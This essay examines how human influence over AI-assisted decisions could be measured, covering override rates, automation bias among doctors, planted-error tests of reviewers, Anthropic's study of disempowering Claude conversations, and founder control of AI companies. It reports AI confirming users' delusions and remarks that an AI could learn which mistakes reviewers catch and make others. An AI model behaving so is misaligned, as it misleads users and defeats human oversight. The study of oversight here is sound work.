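One reply to the sceptics comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who accepted that researchers' values determine what they think worth studying but held that a sound result must be valid even for people who don't share those values. The philosopher Ernest Nagel similarly separated judging whether something fits a description from judging whether it is good. A physiologist can find that an animal is anaemic by examining its blood, whether or not they think anaemia is bad.

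This reply works well for many indicators. Women's share of seats in parliament is the same number for a feminist and for someone who thinks women should stay out of politics. Labour's share of income is also descriptive, even if someone chose to measure it because of their values.

The reply is weaker for manipulation, because there is no accepted equivalent of a blood test. One solution is to define manipulation by something observable. Bachrach and Baratz treated it as compliance by people who don't recognise the source or the exact nature of what is being asked of them. Two researchers with opposite politics could agree on how often that happens. But this narrower definition might not count an AI that openly flattered people into new wants, so it makes agreement easier by leaving out some of what worried Lukes.

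A definition by the political scientist Keith Dowding avoids judgements about interests. As *power and luck* (2012) quotes it, power is the probability of getting what you want in all the possible worlds that differ from this one only in what everyone else wants. This separates power from luck. If people are content only because their government happens to want the same things, they wouldn't get those things in worlds where it wanted something else, so they have little power. Unlike a satisfaction measure, Dowding's definition doesn't count contentment as influence. But it still takes a person's own wants as given. Voters who could impose their wishes on any government would score very high even if an AI had supplied all their wishes.

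Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, suggests that the search for one correct concept of power is a mistake. He thinks power is a family of related concepts, including the power to do things, power over others and domination, and he denies that this leads to relativism. If he is right, researchers could end some disputes over measuring human influence by giving these concepts different names. However, a government deciding whether to restrict AI would still need to know which of them mattered most.

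### Comparisons that hold under different weights

Researchers can also report results under several sets of weights and see which conclusions change. In the invented example below, 2025 is the starting point, and A and B are two possible outcomes in 2035. The economic weights give 60% to labour's share of income and 20% to each of the other two indicators. The civic weights give 20% to labour's share and 40% to each of the others.

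| | Labour's share of income | Major decisions people can overturn | Human share of popular content | Score with economic weights | Score with civic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 | 72 |
| Outcome A | 50 | 75 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Outcome B | 40 | 90 | 80 | 58 | 76 |

Outcome A is a decline under both sets of weights, and it would be a decline under any others, because all three indicators fall. In general, if *w*ᵢ is the weight on indicator *i* and *d*ᵢ is its change, the total change is

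Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

which must be negative if every *d*ᵢ is negative and no weight is. People who disagree completely about what matters would therefore still have to agree that influence, as these indicators measure it, had fallen.

Whether outcome B is a decline depends on the weights. If the other two indicators have equal weight, B is worse than 2025 when labour's share has more than a third of the total weight, and better when it has less. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting one score, because readers can see how much weight they would have to give labour's share to reach each conclusion.

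B also scores higher than A under both sets of weights, but A would score higher if labour's share had more than about 69% of the weight. Testing only two sets can therefore make a result look more secure than it is.

Among Dahl's senators, for example, George ranked above Millikin on both foreign policy and tax, so no choice of weights would make Millikin more influential on those subjects. Dahl's strictest test for comparing scope works similarly. One person's power has a greater scope than another's only if it includes everything in the other's and something more. Under a standard this strict, many pairs, such as Magnuson and Millikin, have no definite order.

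This method suits gradual disempowerment better than many other theories, because the theory's final step predicts that many systems will drift together. If that happened, most indicators should fall, and the choice of weights would matter much less. But every extra indicator makes a unanimous result less likely, and someone who wanted to deny a decline could add an indicator that was bound to rise.

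Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one main measure in advance and using others to test whether the result depends on the researchers' values. They cite two studies that did this with women's groups in rural Nepal. The main measure was whether women acted for their own reasons or because of pressure from others. The other measures were who made household decisions and how much power women thought they had. The studies found little evidence that the groups had empowered women on any measure. This suggests that the result did not depend on one definition of empowerment, although it is also possible that none of the measures was sensitive enough to detect a change.

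Changing the weights can't settle a dispute over whether an indicator should count for or against influence. One assessor counts the Nepalese husband's proposal as a gain and another counts it as a loss, however much weight each gives it. The same difficulty arises when an AI has shaped what people want. A researcher could score people's influence twice, once by the wants they have now and once by the wants of a similar group with little exposure to AI. If both scores fell, the decline would be hard to dismiss. But if an AI had changed what people wanted, the first score would probably rise while the second fell. Someone who takes people's wants as they are would see a gain in influence, and Lukes would probably see a loss.

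## Whether handing decisions to AI reduces human influence

When people hand more decisions to AI, they may be losing influence, or they may be using a powerful tool to get more of what they want. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish between these cases. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose anything important, and many people would be glad that the AI was doing so much valuable work. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose many of these metrics, list the distinction as an open research question.

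Using AI can increase some people's influence and reduce that of others in the same office. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied the use of generative AI at more than 20 companies, including a commercial property firm. Its brokers often had to ask a technical team for market data, and the firm wanted to let them ask an AI instead. This change would increase any count of AI use. The brokers would gain influence if they could check their assumptions without waiting, but the technical team would lose some control over which figures the brokers saw.

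Boudreaux told RAND that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. But he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Researchers could also test whether reviewers catch planted errors, ask users about their experience, and check whether people could still do the work themselves.

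### Override rates

The override rate can fall because people accept bad advice they would once have rejected, which suggests a loss of influence, or because the AI has improved. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will overrule it in only about one of every hundred decisions.

Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The override rate is then

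(1 − *a*)*c* + *af*.

Very different reviewers can have the same rate, as these invented cases show.

| Reviewer | AI accuracy | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with a weaker AI | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Perfect, with a stronger AI | 99% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Rejects one in a hundred at random | 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Approves everything | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

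Even a rate of zero over a short period proves little. An AI that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 decisions, and a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to overrule. Researchers therefore need to measure *c* and *f* separately, which they can do only if they know the right answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 doctors working in dermatology changed their answers after seeing an AI system's. Each doctor first answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the AI's answer with citations to medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the AI's answer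 64.3% of the time when it was right, and doctors who had been right kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong.

The override rate alone would have made the doctors' oversight look more effective than it was. In 219 cases, either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. The doctors declined the AI's answer in 92 of these (42%), but the AI was right in 61 of those 92.

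The published counts also imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of influence too, because doctors who accepted every answer would have stopped none of the AI's mistakes.

The doctors resisted the AI's wrong advice much less often when they thought a citation supported it. They kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small. The doctors also judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, a reviewer who usually resists wrong advice may fail to do so when it is persuasive.

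This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect. The paper also describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

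If that pattern holds more widely, it strengthens Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy would have little reason to keep paying for a review that didn't improve it.

### Time and authority

People who have no time to examine a recommendation can hardly have a good reason to reject it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they don't get longer when the AI's work becomes more complex. A third is that reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Even a careful reviewer who has to approve 960 actions in an eight-hour day has only 30 seconds for each on average.

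However, a quick review can still be careful. Armstrong and Shah point out that experienced doctors should be able to check an AI's notes on a patient's visit quickly, because they know what a proper note looks like. Comparing each reviewer's times on easy and difficult cases would therefore be better than setting a minimum time for everyone. Using AI can also slow people down. In one trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 took longer over patient-care tasks and scored higher on them.

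The scope of an AI's authority is easier to record, since an organisation can list what the AI may do without asking. A longer list suggests a loss of human influence if nobody chose to extend it or if nobody could shorten it. Armstrong and Shah found that some AI features arrived inside software that companies already used, such as Salesforce, so neither the companies nor their workers had a choice about adopting them. By contrast, an insurer might let an AI settle every claim below a certain limit. The insurer would hand over many decisions, but its managers could take them back by lowering the limit the next day.

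Human influence also depends on which part of a task the AI performs. One technology company in the study used a language model to summarise and sort customers' enquiries, but not to answer them, because managers couldn't predict exactly what it would say. A simpler program sent the same fixed reply to every enquiry of a given kind. The company still determined what customers read, even though machines handled these enquiries from start to finish.

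### Planted errors

Rubber-stamping means approving an AI's decisions without a check that could lead to a refusal. Krueger suggests testing for it by sending reviewers examples they should flag. Mitchell and colleagues call such examples canaries, and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Armstrong and Shah recommend random checks like those in airport security. They worry that workers may use AI to produce work that looks impressive but contains mistakes, because managers will probably never trace the mistakes back to them.

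A high rate of missed errors is better evidence of lost influence than a low override rate, because the researcher knows that the reviewer should have objected. Planting errors is also much faster than waiting for real ones. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer has to check about 2,000 recommendations to see 20 mistakes, whereas a researcher could plant 20 in a week. The result would still be approximate, because a reviewer who catches only 86% of errors has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20.

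A commenter on Krueger's post welcomed the idea but said the test would focus on errors that are easy to define and expect, and would ignore institutional reasons for failing to act. Staff may notice a problem but say nothing because they fear legal liability, or their organisation may respond too slowly to a report. Suppose reviewers notice and report 90% of errors, but their organisation acts in time on only 30% of the reports. The test would give the reviewers a score of 90%, although human oversight would prevent only 27% of the errors. A better test would follow each report until somebody changed the decision or let it stand.

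There are other ways to pass the test without having much influence. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, especially if their pay depends on catching them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of distortion, and that employers could use the results to monitor staff for other purposes. An AI that learned which mistakes reviewers usually notice could also make different ones. Finally, reviewers may catch errors without having any say over goals. A loan officer might spot every miscalculated income but have no say over who ought to get a loan.

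### What users report

If more people said that they no longer made their own decisions, or that they regretted following an AI's advice, that would suggest a loss of influence. Some of the best evidence on how far to trust such reports comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

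The study defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Researchers usually can't tell from a conversation what someone's values are, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe cases included an AI confirming a user's delusions, a user systematically leaving moral judgements to the AI, and a user handing over decisions in many areas of life.

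Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but they could still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The low rates are also sensitive to classification errors. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the severe cases in the first row would be false alarms. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other, but this is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale.

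The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people may never return to tell Claude what happened.

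Software development accounted for around 40% of conversations, but under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. This supports Krueger's point about code. However, the researchers filtered out purely technical conversations before the detailed rating, and their definitions concern delusions and personal values, so the study would probably miss a programmer who approved code without understanding it.

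The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the rise. But the people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

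Better models could also have produced the rise. Suppose that 5 of 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 45 are complaints about Claude's mistakes. If a better model eliminates 40 of the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to over 8%, even though the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed.

User ratings are the strongest reason to be careful with self-reports. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgements that were not really their own, partly by definition, since regret was one of the signs. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A survey would therefore do better to ask people some time after a decision than when they make it, though it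 would still miss people who never discovered that the AI had misled them.

Anthropic notes that users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answers. People who willingly hand over a decision can keep their influence over it as long as they can take it back.

### Whether people could take the work back

Boudreaux lists lost skills as one reason people might be unable to recover control. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's societal impacts team, proposes measuring how much people's skills decline when they use AI, whether institutions become locked into particular tools, and how easily people could take back control.

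One way to test this is to switch the AI off for a while. People nearly always do worse without a useful tool, so the right comparison is with how they did before they had it. Suppose a team got 70 cases in 100 right before it had AI, 83 with AI, and 60 when it worked without AI again a year later. The fall from 83 to 60 shows how much the team now relies on the AI, but only the fall from 70 to 60 suggests a loss of skill. The team's influence would be in doubt if it also regained that skill slowly and nobody else could do the work.

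However, *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. Someone who has GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. This seems right for most travellers, but an institution may need a skill it rarely uses. A tax office that couldn't assess returns without one company's AI would find it hard to refuse that company's terms.

The test should include difficult cases. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them to deal with rare emergencies. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They recommend that these people regularly do the underlying work without AI, to maintain their skills and reveal any decline.

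The evidence for loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Armstrong and Shah describe an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a research task showed far less brain activity, and remembered less of their work, than those who used a search engine or their own memory. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence of reduced brain connectivity when people write essays with AI. These results suggest that people think less about a task when AI helps, but showing that they lose skills they once had would require testing the same people without AI over months or years.

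Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow, that the user must authorise. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it is still uncertain whether people would get better at overseeing them with practice.

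### Workers who become supervisors

The companies that Armstrong and Shah studied show how these questions arise at work. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. The companies were mostly large employers in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property.

Where these companies used generative AI, workers increasingly supervised tasks they had previously done themselves. One insurer, for example, planned to have field agents check what an AI found in manuals instead of searching the manuals themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists, who once operated mills by hand and now oversee computer-controlled ones. They found no significant layoffs linked to AI and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

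A supervisor may have a great deal of influence or almost none. People who run nuclear power stations supervise automated systems and have interesting, well-paid jobs, while those who supervise factory equipment often earn less. Knowledge seems to make much of the difference. One pharmaceutical company used AI to draft parts of its applications for drug approval. Armstrong and Shah argue that an experienced employee could check and correct the drafts, but that a novice could not, and so could not rely on them. Both would have the same formal right to reject a draft, but the novice would rarely know when to use it.

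Some findings suggest that people kept their influence. Workers had considerable freedom over how they used AI, and could avoid it when they didn't trust it. Companies chose which problems to apply it to, and shelved some applications they had tried. But the study relied mostly on interviews. The researchers didn't report override rates or plant errors, so they can't show how often the new supervisors changed an outcome. They also acknowledge that large, established firms change slowly, and the companies only began discussing AI agents near the end of the research.

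### From individuals to institutions

None of this evidence directly measures whether institutions have become less responsive to people. *Who's in Charge?* says that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of individual disempowerment it measures. Workers whose employers replaced them with AI could have accurate beliefs and authentic values and still have no influence over the economy. Many people might also follow bad advice about their relationships without changing how governments or firms behave.

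An institution can also be harder or easier to mislead than its members. Suppose three doctors decide by majority. Each starts with the right answer and has a 35% chance of switching to the AI's wrong one, roughly the overall rate that Chanda and colleagues found. The group will then go wrong only 28% of the time. But if the chance of switching is 65%, as it was when the citations seemed to support the AI, the group will go wrong 72% of the time. Both figures assume that the doctors judge independently, without influencing one another.

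Similarly, an institution can lose a skill even if none of its members do. Armstrong and Shah describe American manufacturers where many experts are close to retirement, a growing share of workers are young, and AI could help these newcomers troubleshoot machines. If the newcomers never learned to do this alone, the factory would eventually be unable to run without AI. A test that followed each worker over time might find no decline, because the experts would keep their skills until they left and the newcomers would never have had them.

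Mitchell and colleagues suggest that individual failures could spread through training. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so if tired reviewers approve plans they have barely read, the systems may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then check even less. *Who's in Charge?* includes a limited test of a related idea. The researchers took a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and helps to train assistants, and used it to choose among Claude's responses to 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed how often they were disempowering, so on these prompts the training signal neither encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

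A stronger test would follow decisions through an institution for several years. A benefits agency could introduce AI in a random half of its offices and record how often objections from staff or claimants changed an outcome, whether managers could narrow the AI's role, and how each office coped when the AI was off. Human influence would have fallen if the offices with AI became less likely to correct known mistakes and less able to work without it, even if their decisions improved on average. The result might not apply to private firms, because a benefits agency faces no competitive pressure to cut human oversight.

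## Whose influence is measured and against what past

"Human influence" can mean the influence of any human, of the average human, or of humanity acting together, and one can rise while another falls. For example, a benefits agency could keep AI out of its decisions by leaving all of them to its director. A person would still make each decision, but the agency's staff and claimants would lose influence.

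An AI that replaced a corrupt official would reduce the number of decisions that humans make. But if it considered every appeal on its merits, the typical claimant would have more influence over the result than before. Giving everybody a capable AI assistant could help most people get what they want individually while making it harder for them to act together, for instance if firms and states began to compete so fast that no agreement to slow down could hold. If one government controlled all the AI in the world, humanity might be able to change course very quickly, but most people would have no say in the direction.

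The best guide to the typical person's position is the median, because the mean stays the same if one person takes everyone else's influence.

Collective influence is harder to define. If everyone agreed, humanity could do whatever its most powerful member could do, so a measure that assumed agreement would show no loss of control as long as even one person still had control. A useful measure would have to account for how hard it is for people to reach and enforce agreements.

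### Human control in few hands

Control of an AI company can be entirely human and still be held by very few people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds this share. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that all the ordinary voting shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many there are. The founders' share has no economic rights, so each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how its votes are cast. The main exception is the board, because a trust with five seats elects most of the directors.

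Every decisive coalition in this structure is human. On an ordinary motion, the founders' share wins however the other shareholders vote, so its Banzhaf index is 100% and theirs is zero, even though they have nearly half the votes. If the founders decide by simple majority, any four of them can decide the motion. According to Lichtenberg, the share follows the other shareholders' votes if a majority of the founders can't agree, so those shareholders affect the outcome only when the founders are split.

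SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is similar. Elon Musk has about 42% of the rights to its cash flow but over 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Founders kept control this way long before AI, though the practice has become more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

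Humans hold all the votes in both companies, but the typical person has almost no influence over either.

### Losing influence to people and losing it to AI

The typical person can lose influence to AI or to other people, and a simple calculation separates the two. Let *H* be the share of all influence that humans have, and *m* the typical person's share of human influence. The typical person's share of all influence is then

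*H* × *m*.

Suppose that a hundred people each start with 1% of all influence and AI has none. Later, humans together have 80%, but one person has most of that, and the typical person has only 0.1% of the human share. The typical person's share of all influence has fallen from 1% to 0.08%, a factor of 12.5. The transfer to AI accounts for a factor of 1.25 and the concentration among people for a factor of 10. Someone who tracked only *H* would miss most of the typical person's loss.

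*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track how AI shifts power between groups of people. It starts with four groups: academia, the technology sector, government, and civil society, which includes the public at large. Each group can have power over each of the other three, so there are twelve relationships to assess.

For each relationship, the index would record six things, most of which come from Dahl's work. If a technology company influences a university, the company's *bases* are its resources, such as money, data and computing power. Its *means* are how it uses them, for example by funding projects or hiring researchers. The *scope* is what it can change, such as the subjects the university studies, and the *degree* is how much more likely it makes each change. The last two are what the company gives up to exert its influence and what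 the university gives up by complying.

Kim and colleagues think it would be futile to describe a group's power with one absolute number. They would instead publish a profile of each group, figures for each relationship and a written report. So far they have set out only the concept, and they recommend that experts from all four groups settle the details by the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until the answers stabilise. Without anonymity, someone from a small charity might defer to someone from a large AI company. Kim and colleagues tentatively think the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups.

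By design, the index excludes the power of algorithms themselves. Suppose a technology company uses AI to lobby the government, and its executives at first choose what to lobby for but later approve whatever the AI suggests. Influence would have passed from people to AI, but the index would show the technology sector with the same power over government. The index could also miss changes in the typical person's influence, because a few large charities might gain influence while most of civil society lost it. It would therefore usefully complement a measure of transfer to AI, but could not replace one.

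### Whether most people ever had much influence

Some would say that most people never had much influence to lose. The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with what different groups wanted. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and recorded where 43 major interest groups stood.

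The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately, with coefficients of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. When they put all three into one model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03. The other two barely changed, at 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get what they want mainly when richer people or organised groups want it too.

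Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected that the two income groups' preferences are too similar for the model to distinguish reliably. Their correlation was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a coefficient of about 0.4, and the method estimated it at almost zero in over 20% of trials.

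Gilens replied that the simulation was flawed. Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets, and those he kept had unusually weak effects for average citizens. He had also converted the outcomes to yes or no in a way that shrank the coefficients. Without these two steps, under 1% of trials gave an estimate near zero. This seems a good answer to the simulation.

Bashir found that average citizens got the result they wanted in 47% of the 185 cases where they and the affluent were on opposite sides. But people can get the result they want without having caused it. About two-thirds of all the proposed changes failed, so a group that opposed every change would have won two-thirds of the time without doing anything. When the two groups disagreed, average citizens were more often the ones who opposed the change.

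In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also counted wins. They found that when the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich won somewhat more often, but not significantly so. The poor did slightly worse than the others, mostly because the middle and the rich could block policies.

The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy could follow the preferences of the affluent and still give middle-income people much of what they wanted, because the two groups' views overlap. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that influence over policy is distinct from agreement with it. He was surely right, and Dowding separates power from luck for the same reason.

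### Simpson's paradox

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more serious criticism. Gilens had earlier tried to avoid the overlap by studying only policies on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. On 723 such policies, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for people at the 10th percentile. Enns shows that selecting policies this way can by itself produce such a result. This invented example has the same structure.

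| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Across all four policies, the poor seem to have no influence. Whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them support a policy, its average chance of adoption is 40%. The chance rises by five points for every ten-point increase in support among the rich. But among A and B, which the rich like more, the chance also rises with the poor's support, and the same is true among C and D, which the poor like more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

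Two explanations fit these four policies perfectly. The government may follow only the rich, or it may follow only the poor while policies that the rich like more have a 20-point advantage for some other reason, such as support from business lobbies.

When Enns allowed for a head start in the real data, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He doesn't conclude that the two groups had equal influence, because in simulations with a similar correction he got almost the same estimates whether only the affluent or only the poor influenced policy. The data therefore can't show which group the government followed.

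The head start may itself be a sign of influence. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that it sounded close to the usual view that the rich have more say. Enns replied that the head start also applies to policies that most of the affluent dislike. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. A better chance of adoption would not have helped the large majority of the affluent who didn't want the cut. This is a fair point, but Enns leaves open why the head start exists.

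None of these estimates covers the very rich. According to Enns, a family at the 90th percentile of income made just over $155,000 in 2022, which is what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Even a perfect estimate of that family's influence would be little help in estimating Musk's.

### Why preferences have to differ

Enns had more success separating the influence of the public as a whole from that of interest groups, because the public's preferences were almost unrelated to the groups' positions. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. These coefficients are on a different scale from the earlier ones. They suggest that the public has some influence but don't prove it, since policy could be following some other group that usually agrees with the public.

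Researchers can separate two groups' influence only if the groups want different things often enough. If *r* is the correlation between their preferences, researchers need about

1/(1 − *r*²)

times as many cases to reach the same precision as they would if the preferences were unrelated. That is 2.6 times as many at a correlation of 0.78, 8.6 times at 0.94 and about 50 times at 0.99. Studying only the disagreements is not a safe shortcut, because it can create the paradox that Enns describes.

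The same difficulty will probably arise with people and AI, because developers train AI on human feedback and people often accept its answers. If an AI's advice nearly always matches what a minister wants, researchers can hardly tell from the minister's decisions which of them is deciding. They would learn more if they recorded the minister's preference before the minister saw the AI's advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with doctors. They would have to do this early, because disagreements may become rarer as the minister comes to rely on the AI.

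### The choice of starting point

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societal systems broadly give people what they want. A critic on a discussion forum objects that they never measure this, and that American education, media and government may have been failing people well before AI. The critic relies partly on a result from Gilens and Page that now looks much less secure, but is right that showing a decline requires a measured starting value.

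Guessing how much influence people had in the past could badly exaggerate the effect of AI. Suppose a survey in 2035 finds that people can change 30% of the decisions that affect them. If researchers assume the figure was once 90%, people will seem to have lost most of their influence to AI. If the actual figure was 35%, they have lost very little, and AI might not be responsible even for that.

Researchers also need to account for earlier trends. Suppose an index of influence stood at 60 in 2005, 55 in 2015, 50 in 2025 and 42 in 2035. It fell by 8 points in the last decade, but it had already been falling by 5 points a decade, which leaves 3 points that might be due to AI. The forum critic also suggests that weak institutions will come to depend on AI faster. If so, researchers couldn't simply subtract the old trend, because the earlier decline would have contributed to the later one.

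The starting year can also decide the result. Most American women could not vote in national elections before 1920, and many Black people in the South could not vote in practice before 1965. A comparison with 1900 might show that the typical American had gained influence by 2035, even if AI had reversed half the gains. A comparison with the year when influence peaked would show a loss whatever AI did. For a claim about AI, the best starting point is probably the last few years before AI came into wide use, with earlier decades included to show the trend. Choosing those years doesn't imply that people had enough influence then.

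The starting value also depends on whose influence the researcher is measuring. In 2015, people still made nearly all important decisions, so humans as a group held close to 100% of the influence, however unequally it was divided among them. The objection that most people never had much influence is therefore a problem for claims about the average person, but not for the claim that influence is passing from humans to AI.

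### Share and amount

Researchers who agree on a starting point may still disagree about whether people have lost influence if their resources grow but their share shrinks. For example, if people command 80 of 100 units of resources and later 160 of 1,000, their resources double but their share falls from 80% to 16%.

| View | Whether this is a loss |
|---|---|
| Influence as a share of work, income and culture | Yes, because the share has fallen by four-fifths |
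| Influence as the ability to settle decisions | Yes, if decisions go to whoever commands most of the resources |
| Influence as the ability to set and reach goals | Only if people can no longer reliably reach their goals |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power | No, if the extra resources let people reach more goals |

Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. On the view based on decisions, it is a loss because people have gone from a majority to a minority. A fall from 80% to 60% would also be a loss on the first view, but it might not change who can settle a decision.

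Whether the share or the amount matters more depends on what people want to do with their resources. If the price of a car stays the same, they can buy twice as many cars. But the supply of land is fixed, so if everyone bids for it in proportion to their resources, the human share of land falls from 80% to 16%. Lawsuits, election campaigns and wars are more like land than cars, because the result depends on how much the other side can spend. People could therefore become much richer and still lose most of the contests that decide how society is run.

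The extra resources may also never reach the typical person. If a hundred people divide the original 80 units equally, each has 0.8. If their total later doubles to 160 units, but one person has 100 and the others divide the rest equally, each of the other 99 has about 0.6, which is less than before.

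## What current figures show and what would refute the claim

American workers' pay buys slightly more than it did a year ago, but their share of the country's income is the lowest on record. This is consistent with gradual disempowerment, but also with explanations in which AI has no influence of its own. A fair test therefore needs at least one indicator that would change only if people were losing influence to AI.

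### Labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0% of the value those businesses produced, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share fell by 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points, over the year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series. The figure leaves out government, non-profit organisations and farms, and the businesses it covers accounted for about 76% of GDP in 2025.

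A broader measure divides the pay and benefits of all employees by gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts this share at 49.6% for the same quarter, while corporate profits took a record share. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two measures are more than three percentage points apart, so anyone forecasting "labour's share" has to specify which one they are using.

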